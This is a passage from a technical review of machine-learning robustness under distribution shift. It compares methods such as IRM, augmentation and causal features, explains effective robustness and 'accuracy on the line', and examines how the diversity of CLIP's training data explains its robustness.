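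Augmentation also assumes that the alterations do not affect the label. Randomly changing the colours was essential on two synthetic datasets but reduced accuracy on Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images from several hospitals. Wiles and colleagues found no way to tell from a dataset alone which method would work best, and recommended focusing on cases where something is known about the shift.

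A larger comparison by Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, also covered several shifts at once. They trained over 100,000 models and tested 26 algorithms on 168 source-target pairs. Simple augmentation did best overall. The following table gives average accuracies for a few methods, all based on the same small network, ResNet18:

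| Method | Constructed shifts, no pretraining | Constructed shifts, pretraining | Real-world datasets, no pretraining | Real-world datasets, pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| Augmentation (mean of four kinds) | 69.8% | 83.7% | 51.2% | 68.3% |
| Group DRO | 63.3% | 81.2% | 48.2% | 64.4% |
| IRM | 59.8% | 80.3% | 39.5% | 57.9% |

IRM was less accurate than ordinary training in all four columns. Augmentation was more accurate in three, but on the real-world datasets it helped only when combined with pretraining. The evidence from real shifts is also limited, because the researchers constructed 165 of the 168 pairs by selecting images from five datasets. The other three pairs come from Camelyon17, a set of satellite images, and a set of wildlife camera photographs.

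Methods that helped with one kind of shift tended to help with the others, even if their inventors had designed them for just one. This slightly weakens the case for matching the method to the shift. If a method worked because its assumption was true, it should do better on the shift it was designed for. A plausible alternative is that the successful methods learn better features, which are useful under many shifts.

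Image benchmarks cannot test the causal idea directly, because nobody can say which pixels are causes, so Nastl and Hardt (2024) used tabular data in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* For each of 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, all with data from several domains, they picked out the inputs that plausibly influence the outcome. They trained some models on these causal features alone and others on all features, then tested both in domains left out of the training data.

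In all 16 tasks, the models with all features were more accurate than the causal models, both on fresh source data and in the new domains. The advantage on source data is expected, because extra inputs carry extra information. The advantage in the new domains contradicts the prediction that non-causal features do more harm than good after a shift. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy after the shift. Algorithms that search for stable or causal relationships automatically did no better than standard ones.

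Both of the earlier explanations may apply. Effects of the outcome can predict it so well that they remain useful even after they become much less reliable, as in the toxin example. And if important causes are missing from the data, even the causal features may not be stable.

### Whether the benchmarks could have shown a benefit

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that many of these comparisons could not have shown a benefit. Removing a spurious feature improves accuracy on the target only if using that feature lowers accuracy there, and in many popular benchmarks it does not.

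Suppose the colour in Colored MNIST matched the label in 80% of test images instead of 10%. That would still be below the training average of 85%, but a model that relied entirely on colour would be right 80% of the time, compared with at most 75% for a model that ignored it. ERM would score higher than IRM even though it had learned the shortcut that IRM is meant to avoid. IRM can show a benefit only if colour matches the label in fewer than 75% of test images.

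Salaudeen and colleagues derived general conditions under which a benchmark reveals whether a model relies on spurious features. Under these conditions, models with higher ID accuracy should not reliably have higher OOD accuracy. But in most leading benchmarks, models with higher ID accuracy do reliably have higher OOD accuracy, including on many datasets in DomainBed and WILDS, a widely used collection of real-world shifts. *Spawrious* (2023) had already pointed out that DomainBed, apart from Colored MNIST, does not focus on spurious correlations.

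Spurious features can do harm outside the benchmarks. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to detect a collapsed lung from X-rays. Many of the positive images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition, and the model used the tube as a cue. Such a model can score well on a test set full of treated patients and still miss the untreated ones, who most need a diagnosis.

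The argument is a good reason not to conclude from DomainBed that removing spurious features is pointless. But it does not show that IRM or similar methods remove them, and the tests with harmful spurious features are not very encouraging. In the shifts constructed by Wiles and colleagues and by Jeon and colleagues, the spurious correlation disappears in the target, yet the specialized methods gained little. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports that such methods clearly beat ERM on clinical data only when an artificial correlation was so extreme that ERM did worse than chance once the correlation reversed. Even then, they did much worse than a model trained without the spurious feature.

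The argument also does not change what the results on real shifts mean in practice. A benchmark in which spurious features stay useful is a poor test of IRM, but it may represent many applications well. A state agency whose data resemble those of Nastl and Hardt would still do better using all the features. The important question is how often spurious features become harmful in practice, and the answer may depend on whether one looks at the whole target or at parts of it.

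In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used benchmarks for subsets of the target data on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse. They found some, a few of which contained more than half of the target data. Because they searched for exactly this pattern, finding it is weaker evidence than it would be in subsets chosen beforehand. Still, they describe the subsets as coherent in content, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Similarly, the method in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) was only competitive on average across domains, but it beat all the alternatives in the worst domain. A hospital that cares about its worst-served patients may therefore find invariance methods useful even where ERM does better on average.

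The proposed check on benchmarks also has a weakness, because a negative relationship between ID and OOD accuracy can depend on how the models were trained as well as on the shift in the benchmark. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that noisy training labels can turn a positive relationship negative. On satellite images, models with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy if they had fitted noisy labels completely, but higher OOD accuracy if the labels were clean or training stopped early.

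A small number of labelled target cases can sometimes show whether a suspicious feature will help or harm prediction in a particular target. Kostin and colleagues studied this for linear regression, where causal knowledge narrows the choice to a few candidate sets of features. If the best candidate's target error is lower than the others' by a margin Δ, their procedure needs on the order of 1/Δ labelled target cases to benefit from that candidate, provided source data are plentiful and the inputs do not shift too much. Ordinary cross-validation may need on the order of 1/Δ². For a margin of 0.01, that is roughly 100 cases instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. Large shifts tend to produce large margins, so causal knowledge helps most when the source and target are very different. When the margin is too small for the available labels, no method can reliably pick the better candidate, but picking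 the wrong one adds little error.

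## Measuring robustness apart from ordinary accuracy

Most of the comparisons so far rank methods by their accuracy on the target. Users care about that accuracy, but it does not show that a method makes models more robust, because a model that is better at the task in general will usually do better on the target too. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure that separates robustness from ordinary accuracy.

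### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues give an example with two models. Model A is right on 80% of source cases and 75% of target cases, and model B on 90% and 76%. Model B does slightly better on the target, but its accuracy drops 14 percentage points from source to target, while model A's drops only five. The researchers would therefore call model A more robust.

The size of the drop is a poor measure on its own, because it normally changes as models improve. To find out what is normal, one measures the ID and OOD accuracy of many standard models and fits a line through the results. The line relates the log-odds, logit(a) = ln(a / (1 − a)), and not the accuracies a themselves, so it can never predict an accuracy above 100%. A model with ID accuracy x has an expected OOD accuracy β(x), given by

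logit β(x) = w · logit(x) + b,

where w and b come from the fit. Effective robustness is the difference between the actual and the expected OOD accuracy:

ρ = OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy).

Suppose w = 1 and b = −ln 2, which means the odds of a correct answer are half as high on the target as on the source. Model A's odds are 4 to 1 on the source, so we expect 2 to 1 on the target, or 67% accuracy.

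| | ID accuracy | Expected OOD accuracy | Actual OOD accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 66.7% | 75% | +8.3 points |
| Model B | 90% | 81.8% | 76% | −5.8 points |
| Model C, on the line | 90% | 81.8% | 81.8% | 0 |
| Model C, guessing half the time | 45% | 29.0% | 40.9% | +11.9 points |

On this line, the expected drop shrinks from 13 points at 80% ID accuracy to 8 points at 90%. A new model with a smaller drop may therefore be no more robust than the old one.

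The last row shows that effective robustness can mislead on its own. There, model C answers at random half the time, on a task with so many classes that random answers are almost always wrong. This makes the model useless but gives it the highest effective robustness in the table. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) point out in *Accuracy on the Line* that mixing in random answers can lift a model above the line. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness, which is the change in OOD accuracy that a method produces. The guessing model's relative robustness is −41 points. A useful method has to score above zero on both measures.

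Other researchers control for ID accuracy with partial correlations, which measure how two quantities vary together when a third is held fixed. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of gradually increasing changes to images, larger versions of one network lost less accuracy than smaller ones. But at a given ID accuracy, larger versions tended to have lower OOD accuracy (a partial correlation of −0.36), so their advantage came from their higher ID accuracy. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) applies the same control to language models before testing whether success on one target predicts success on another. Without this control, almost any two targets would look related, because good models tend to do well on both.

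### ImageNet-V2 and the 2020 comparison

The idea of a baseline grew out of attempts to replicate well-known test sets, such as Benjamin Recht and colleagues' ImageNet-V2. Models scored lower on ImageNet-V2 than on the original test set, but recent gains on the original images carried over almost perfectly to the new ones. Across 78 standard models, a line relating accuracy on the two test sets explained practically all of the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-V2. One possible explanation for the lower scores was that years of competition had tuned the models to the original images, but in that case the recent gains should have largely disappeared on the new ones.

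Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reports a similar result for SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. Models tested on new questions from the same source showed no sign of having overfitted the old test set. Every model scored lower on questions about other kinds of text, but the ranking of the models often stayed the same.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Most conditions were synthetic, such as blur, noise or adversarial changes (tiny alterations chosen to fool the model). Seven were natural shifts that used unmodified images, including photographs of objects in unusual scenes, neighbouring frames of a video, and ImageNet-V2.

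The 86 models with a robustness method had little or no effective robustness on most of the natural shifts. Robustness to synthetic shifts was also a poor predictor of robustness to natural ones. Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 had a correlation of 0.24 with resistance to image corruptions and −0.05 with resistance to adversarial changes. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of video frames, but their relative robustness there averaged −8.5 points, which means they were less accurate on those frames than the ordinary models.

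Training on much more data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small and uneven. One network trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of 1.1 points on ImageNet-V2, meaning its accuracy dropped 7.5 points instead of the expected 8.6. Another trained on the same images scored −0.2. Models trained on a billion Instagram pictures, about 1,000 times as many as in ImageNet, reached 1.5 points. Taori and colleagues concluded that even this much data was far from closing the gap.

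They also trained models on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet. Using less data or removing whole categories lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged. This suggests that the gains from the larger datasets came from their variety rather than their size. The experiment could not rule out that size begins to matter only beyond ImageNet's scale.

The conclusion about robustness methods also depends on which shift is tested. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renderings of ImageNet's categories, a combination of two augmentation methods had an effective robustness of 11 points, and the best model with extra data had 29. The study included no models trained with DRO because the researchers knew of none for ImageNet. It also predates CLIP, which had much higher effective robustness.

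### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues showed that the pattern extends well beyond replicated test sets. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and ran over 100,000 evaluations. For each pair of source and target they fitted a line after a transformation very similar to the logit. R² is the share of the variation in transformed OOD accuracy that the line explains:

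| Source and target | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) to a similar set from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 to 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Rendered objects to new lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| Wildlife cameras to new locations, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras to new locations, models without pretraining | 63 | 0.536 |

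Changing the architecture, the settings, the length of training or the share of CIFAR-10 training images used (from 1% to 80%) moved models along the line but hardly ever off it. Pretraining on ImageNet put models on a different line for the wildlife photographs, but not for the satellite images.

This regularity is surprising, because the bounds from domain adaptation theory limit only how far apart ID and OOD accuracy can be. They allow two models with the same ID accuracy to differ widely on the target. Miller and colleagues offer a simple setting in which a line does appear. There are two classes, y = 1 and y = −1. The inputs have d dimensions and are normally distributed around y · μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. On the target, the centres move to y · (αμ + βΔ), where Δ is a random direction, and the standard deviation becomes γσ. A linear classifier with weights θ of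 length 1 then satisfies

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/γσ) · (θ·Δ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last term is the only one that can push a classifier off the line. It depends on how well θ lines up with Δ, and in many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one. With 10,000 inputs, θ·Δ is typically about 0.01.

The argument requires that the shift be unrelated to what the classifier has learned. This condition fails when the shift reverses a spurious feature on which only some classifiers rely heavily. For those classifiers, θ·Δ is large, and they end up far below the rest. Pretraining data that contain information about Δ can also break the pattern by putting a model above the line.

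Where the line holds, a team can choose the model with the highest ID accuracy and be confident that it is also the best on the target, without any target data or any assumption about what will change. Ordinary progress in machine learning then also improves performance under distribution shift. For example, if the odds of a correct answer halve on the target, a hospital that needs 90% accuracy there can use a model with 94.7% accuracy on the source. Since robustness methods rarely raise target accuracy above the line, improving models in general looked like a sufficient remedy, and perhaps the only one that worked.

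Miller and colleagues concluded that researchers should not work only on in-distribution (ID) accuracy, because some shifts in their experiments showed no clear linear relationship between ID and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. In Camelyon17, where the target is tissue images from a new hospital, models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies ranging from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. When random noise was added to CIFAR-10 images, the linear fit had an R² of only 0.44. R² rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as real images, as an extension of their theory predicts.

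### Tabular data with and without a line

The line is much less reliable in tabular data. For each of seven shifts in WhyShift, Liu and colleagues plotted 22 algorithms with 200 configurations each. The table also gives the share of the accuracy loss that they attributed to outcome shift:

| Task and shift | Share from outcome shift | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Income, younger to older Californians (constructed) | 0% | 0.84 |
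| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Accident severity, California to Oregon | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 62% | 0.38 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 82% | 0.37 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 89% | 0.19 |
| Taxi rides, New York City to Bogotá | 100% | 0.51 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that accuracy on the line fails under outcome shift. The two shifts dominated by changes in the inputs do have the best fits. Among the other five, however, the fit does not get worse as the share of outcome shift rises, and the taxi data have both the largest share and the best fit. Seven shifts, which the researchers chose for variety, are too few to establish a rule.

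Outcome shift also need not break the line, which depends on whether the shift affects good and bad models alike. Suppose the target is identical to the source except that 20% of its yes-or-no labels are flipped at random. A model with 90% ID accuracy then has an OOD accuracy of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%, and one with 80% has 68%. The entire drop in accuracy comes from outcome shift, yet the models lie on a perfect line. A shift in the inputs can also break it. In Camelyon17, the hospitals differ mainly in how they stain and photograph the tissue, which changes the inputs, and the models do not fall on a line.

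The Puerto Rican income data show that a shift can favour worse models. A model that predicts a low income for everyone rises in accuracy from 59% in California to 89% in Puerto Rico, where low earners are much more common, while the tuned XGBoost model falls from 81% to a little over 71%. A configuration that predicts low incomes more often may therefore lose accuracy in California and gain it in Puerto Rico. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) reports macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, alongside accuracy, partly to catch such cases. The model that always predicts a low income has a macro F1 of only 47% in Puerto Rico because it identifies none of the high earners.

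*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* seems to contradict Liu and colleagues. Its 15 tasks cover health, finance, education and politics, and it reports a strong linear trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy across 19 methods, with a correlation of 0.81 (an R² of about 0.66).

The choice of shifts is part of the explanation. In TableShift's income task, which holds out a region of the United States, a tuned tree model lost only 1.25 points, compared with a loss of about 10 points between California and Puerto Rico. But TableShift also contains severe shifts, and in the task of predicting pupils' answers at new schools, the loss was 34 points.

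The choice of what to plot probably matters more. TableShift's correlation pools all the tasks, so much of it may arise because tasks that are easy in the source are usually easy in the target too. Suppose two models score 95% and 96% on the source of an easy task, but 90% and 88% on its target. On a hard task, they score 70% and 71% on the source, and 66% and 64% on the target. In each task, the model that does better on the source does worse on the target, yet the correlation across all four points is 0.99.

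TableShift's own analysis suggests that differences between tasks account for most of the variation in OOD accuracy. ID accuracy and the change in outcome frequencies together explain 99% of that variation, and the change in outcome frequencies is the same for every method on a given task. TableShift also kept only the configuration of each method with the highest ID accuracy on each task, whereas Liu and colleagues plotted every configuration, including many that nobody would use.

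The two results are therefore compatible. TableShift's correlation helps predict which tasks will go well, while WhyShift's plots concern choosing a model for one particular shift. A hospital or agency usually faces that choice, and the pooled correlation offers little help with it.

TableShift also shows why the drop in accuracy from source to shifted data is a misleading measure of success. Methods for robustness and domain generalization tended to have smaller drops than ordinary models, but only because they were less accurate on the source data. Their accuracy on the shifted data was no better, and no method consistently beat ordinary tree ensembles.

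### When higher source accuracy means lower target accuracy

Keeping only the models with the highest ID accuracy can hide an inverse relationship between ID and OOD accuracy, which is a more serious problem than a poor fit. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked for such cases in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They trained ten networks on Camelyon17 that differed only in their random starting values, then retrained the last layer of each 100 times, with different random seeds and for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly all ten networks, the retrained versions with slightly higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy.

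The differences in ID accuracy were tiny, so they also trained 24,000 last layers with a method that pushes classifiers to rely on different features. These covered a much wider range of ID accuracy. As ID accuracy increased, OOD accuracy rose to a peak and then fell.

When Teney and colleagues plotted only the standard versions trained for ten passes, with all ten networks together, the points formed a vertical line because ID accuracy was nearly constant while OOD accuracy varied widely. The inverse pattern was not visible in this ordinary comparison. Studies that train every model for a fixed time, or discard models with less than the best ID accuracy, cannot detect such a trade-off. TableShift's procedure has this limitation.

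Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns of varying strength between ID and OOD accuracy in four of five further datasets, this time with standard training methods. In two of these datasets, one of birds photographed against land or water and one of research papers from different years, the stage of training with the highest ID accuracy often did not have the highest OOD accuracy. In those cases, stopping when ID accuracy peaked would have reduced OOD accuracy somewhat.

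Their explanation is the same kind of spurious feature that invariant risk minimization is designed to remove. They prove for linear regression that adding such a feature always reduces error on the source, but increases error on the target if the feature's relationship with the outcome has changed enough. The symptom in the earlier toxin example is such a feature. *Accuracy on the wrong line* attributes inverse relationships to noisy labels combined with many features that are irrelevant to the task.

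Teney and colleagues say it is difficult to estimate how often this happens. On Camelyon17, the most striking patterns came from an unusual training method, and the effect for standard models was small. The best published models on that dataset also beat all the models in the study on both source and target data, so the trade-off is not a fixed limit. Still, a few real examples are enough to show that choosing a model by ID accuracy alone also relies on an assumption about the shift.

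### Models trained on different data

Effective robustness is also harder to measure when models differ in their training data, because it is unclear which test set measures in-distribution accuracy. Researchers comparing CLIP-like models with standard image classifiers used ImageNet to measure it for both, although only the standard classifiers were trained on ImageNet.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that the choice of ID test set can reverse the result. They compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on 15 million captioned pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, using ImageNet-V2 as the OOD test set. The Flickr models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the ID test set, but the ImageNet models appeared more robust when the ID test set was made from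 the Flickr pictures. A model scores lower on an ID test set that does not match its training data. This lowers its expected OOD accuracy, so its actual OOD accuracy looks high by comparison.

Their solution is to use both test sets. If x and z are a model's accuracies on the two, the expected OOD accuracy β(x, z) follows

logit β(x, z) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(z) + b,

which is a plane instead of a line. They fitted it to models trained on either dataset or on mixtures of the two, and repeated the comparison with LAION, a collection of captioned pictures from the internet. Averaged over four targets, the results were:

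| Training data | Effective robustness, ImageNet as the only ID test set | Effective robustness, two ID test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Flickr pictures | 2.6 points | 0.8 points |
| LAION pictures | 6.0 points | 0.0 points |

The plane also predicted OOD accuracy far better than ImageNet accuracy alone did. For models trained on ImageNet, LAION or both, R² on the renderings in ImageNet-R rose from 0.22 to 0.98. Shi and colleagues conclude that CLIP models are generally no more robust than standard classifiers. But larger LAION-trained CLIP models, which the researchers had not used to fit the plane, still scored 7.5 points above expectation on ImageNet-R, compared with 39.8 points when the expectation was based on ImageNet accuracy alone.

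Despite this result, the extra data were useful, because the LAION models are more accurate on drawings than ImageNet models with the same ImageNet accuracy. If internet pictures include many drawings, accuracy on a LAION test set partly measures skill with drawings, and controlling for it removes the benefit of the broader data. Controlling for ImageNet accuracy alone shows that training on LAION helps with drawings, and controlling for LAION accuracy suggests that it helps by making drawings more familiar. A user who needs to classify drawings benefits either way, but someone whose target images are absent from the internet has less reason to expect a gain.

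The method also requires a test set for each model's training data, so it does not work directly for models whose developers keep those data private. Shi and colleagues add that when training sets are very large, it is unclear whether the usual OOD test sets are still out of distribution.

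## What larger and more varied training data gain

In their comparison, Taori and colleagues found small gains from extra training data. CLIP, released a year later, achieved much larger gains and remains the best-known evidence that scale can succeed where modeling assumptions have not.

### How CLIP learns

Ordinary image classifiers learn from pictures that people have sorted into a fixed list of categories. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, instead used text that already accompanies pictures on the internet. They collected 400 million image-caption pairs by searching for images whose text contained one of 500,000 words and phrases and keeping up to 20,000 results for each.

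CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a caption into a list of the same length. Training makes the two lists similar if the image and the caption belong together. Each step uses N = 32,768 pairs. Let s(i, j) be the cosine similarity of image i and caption j, multiplied by a scale factor that is also learned. The loss for image i is then

−ln [e^s(i,i) / (e^s(i,1) + … + e^s(i,N))],

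which is small if the image is much more similar to its own caption than to the other 32,767. The full objective averages this with the same loss for captions. Radford and colleagues had first trained a network to write each caption word by word. Predicting only which words occur, in any order, reached the same ImageNet accuracy three times as fast, and matching whole captions to images was four times faster again.

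After training, CLIP can classify images without labelled examples, which researchers call zero-shot classification. To tell cats from dogs, for instance, it compares each image with the captions "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" and picks the more similar caption.

### Results on natural shifts

The best zero-shot CLIP model classified 76.2% of ImageNet's test images correctly, the same as ResNet-101, an older network trained on ImageNet. On other test sets with the same categories, its advantage over ResNet-101 ranged from about 6 percentage points on ImageNet-V2 to 74 points on ImageNet-A. Across seven natural shifts, CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under shift by up to 75%.

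The 74 points exaggerate the difference. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, and ResNet-101 is a deeper version of the same network, so it was likely to fail on them too. It gets only about 3% right. Radford and colleagues also compared CLIP with Noisy Student, a much stronger ImageNet model that had learned from extra unlabelled images:

| Test set | Content | Zero-shot CLIP | Noisy Student |
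|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Original test photographs | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, same procedure | 70.1% | 80.2% |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong | 77.2% | 84.9% |
| ObjectNet | Objects in unusual positions and places | 72.3% | 68.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 60.2% | 47.6% |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures and other renderings | 88.9% | 74.7% |

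CLIP was better than Noisy Student on sketches, renderings and unusual views, even though its ImageNet accuracy was 12 points lower. Noisy Student was still the better choice for photographs like those in ImageNet-V2, where its higher general accuracy outweighed CLIP's robustness.

Some of CLIP's gain on the seven shifts comes from the fact that its categories can be changed to suit each test set. Two of the test sets consist of video frames with broader categories than ImageNet's, such as "person". An ImageNet model has no such category, so researchers count an answer of "baseball player", "bridegroom" or "scuba diver" as "person", while CLIP can use "person" directly. Tailoring the categories added five points of effective robustness on average, with most of the gain on a few datasets.

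Researchers still use these test sets, for example in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026). Many experiments use a smaller CLIP model that takes little compute to retrain. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) reports that this model's zero-shot accuracy is 62% on ImageNet-V2, 48% on ImageNet-Sketch, 78% on ImageNet-R and 50% on ImageNet-A. These figures do not show the best that image models can do, since the largest CLIP model of 2021 scored 27 points higher on ImageNet-A. Adversarial changes to the images reduced the small model's accuracy to almost zero on all of these test sets, so its robustness to natural shifts did not extend to deliberate attacks. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of models that combine images and text, concludes that image encoders need robustness that generalizes better.

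### Tracing the cause to the training distribution

CLIP differed from earlier image models in several ways. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, considered five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, their distribution, the use of captions in training, the use of captions to define categories at test time, and the contrastive loss function. Radford and colleagues had already found that the architecture made little difference.

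Fang and colleagues ruled out the number of images as the explanation for CLIP's robustness, based on Taori's and Miller's earlier experiments with subsets of datasets. To test the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's training images. They trained one network on these images with the recovered text as captions, as in CLIP, and another on the same images with the usual category labels. Both networks followed about the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy under shift, and neither came close to the original CLIP. Starting from CLIP's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

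They also tried the reverse, keeping varied images but removing most of the language. They used 15 million Flickr pictures, on which CLIP training was known to produce some effective robustness. Their network first learned from the pictures alone, then learned ImageNet's categories from the 11% of pictures whose captions contained the name of exactly one category. Its ImageNet accuracy was 35.7%, compared with 37.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the captions, and its average accuracy under shift was 18.8%, compared with 19.9%. The two models had similar effective robustness.

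The other explanations did no better. Changing the wording of the test-time captions raised effective robustness only by lowering accuracy, as mixing in random guesses does. Networks trained on ImageNet with losses similar to CLIP's had little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that the more varied training distribution was the main cause. Captions matter indirectly, because they allow training on varied images that nobody has sorted into categories.

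*Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) questions whether language plays such a small role. It cites evidence that, with enough data and descriptive, consistent captions, models trained on captions do better on new tasks than models trained on images alone. But performance on new tasks differs from effective robustness, and *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) confirms that zero-shot models trained on ImageNet's images with captions are not robust. That result is consistent with Shi and colleagues' finding that most of CLIP's effective robustness disappears after also controlling for accuracy on its training distribution.

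### Mixing data sources

In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested whether adding more sources improves the training distribution. They used image-caption pairs from six sources, including Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit, the stock-photo company Shutterstock and LAION, and trained CLIP models on 5 to 15 million pairs from each.

No source was best on every test. Shutterstock pictures gave the highest accuracy on sketches, and Reddit pictures gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. On ImageNet-V2, models from all six sources fell along the same line. Radford and colleagues had found similar differences between tasks. In a zero-shot test, a CLIP model trained on Flickr pictures recognized 49% of flowers, compared with 22% for one trained on an equally large sample of their own data, but the Flickr model was worse at recognizing cars.

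When Nguyen and colleagues combined Flickr and LAION pictures, effective robustness was between the levels for the two sources. This was true with 7.5 million pictures from each source and with 15 million, so a model trained on all the available data was less robust than one trained on half as much from the better source. Changing the proportions moved effective robustness smoothly from one level to the other.

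A model similar to Miller and colleagues' explains why. The training inputs of the two classes are centred on y · θ, so θ is the direction that separates them. On the source and target tests, the separating directions are θ₁ and θ₂, and the signal-to-noise ratios are ρ₁ and ρ₂. For many inputs and a large training set, Nguyen and colleagues proved that

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = [ρ₂ · cos(θ₂, θ)] / [ρ₁ · cos(θ₁, θ)] · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy),

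where cos is the cosine of the angle between two directions. The amount of training data affects both sides equally, so it cancels out of the slope. Mixing two sources averages their directions, which gives a slope between those of the two sources.

For example, suppose the target direction is 60° from the source direction, with equal noise in both. Training data that point in the source direction give a slope of 0.5, so a model with 90% ID accuracy has 74% OOD accuracy. Data that point halfway between the two directions give a slope of 1 and, at the same ID accuracy, an OOD accuracy of 90%. An equal mixture of these two kinds of data, with equally strong signals, points 15° from the source direction, which gives a slope of 0.73 and an OOD accuracy of 83%.

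This dilution is only a limited objection to scale. It concerns robustness at a given ID accuracy, and more data usually raise that accuracy. The mixture is also worse only than the best source for a particular target. Someone who does not know the target cannot identify that source, and using a mixture at least avoids training on the worst source alone. Still, the result shows that adding data indiscriminately can make a model less robust to a target that one of the sources already represents well.

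Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing each data source separately on several shifts and then taking more data from the better ones. One can estimate how robust a model trained on a mixture would be, without training it, by averaging the predictions of models trained on the separate sources, because these averages fell on the same line as a model trained on the mixture. Nguyen and colleagues argue that their findings should hold for larger datasets, since small CLIP models lie on the same line as OpenAI's CLIP models.

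### Generalization or coverage

Varied data could help by teaching a model features that work on unfamiliar kinds of images. It could also help by making those kinds familiar, as Shi and colleagues' results suggested for drawings. Radford and colleagues suspected that familiarity partly explained CLIP's success on ImageNet-R. They found that the training data overlapped only slightly with most test sets and that removing the copies changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points, so exact copies of test images did not explain the success.

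Some of CLIP's failures suggest that the coverage of its training data matters. Zero-shot CLIP correctly classified only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, which OpenAI's *CLIP* gives as an example of poor generalization to images that the model's training data did not cover. Logistic regression on the raw pixels, a much simpler method, reaches 92.5% when trained on labelled digits.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested the explanation by removing training images. They started with about 200 million LAION pictures plus ImageNet's training images. For each test sketch, they removed every LAION picture that was more similar to it than the most similar ImageNet image was, so the remaining data were no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet is. This removed 8.3 million pictures, about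 4% of the total.

A CLIP model trained on the remaining pictures classified 44.8% of the sketches correctly, down from 50.2% before the removal. A model trained on ImageNet with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to get about 14%, so about 31 of the original 36 points of advantage remained. On ImageNet-R, a similar removal lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%.

However, a training set with no picture very similar to a particular sketch of a dog can still contain sketches of cats, horses and other dogs. The follow-up paper *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) found that at least 6.4% of the pictures left after the earlier removals were renditions, meaning sketches, paintings and other images with simplified textures.

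This time the researchers removed the whole style. They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand as natural images, renditions or ambiguous, and used them to develop classifiers that sorted the rest. This produced a set of 57 million natural images and another of 16 million renditions. They also removed images of the wrong style from the test sets. CLIP models trained on equally large datasets then had these average accuracies:

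| 57 million training pictures | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural images, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random LAION pictures | 37.0% | 39.6% |

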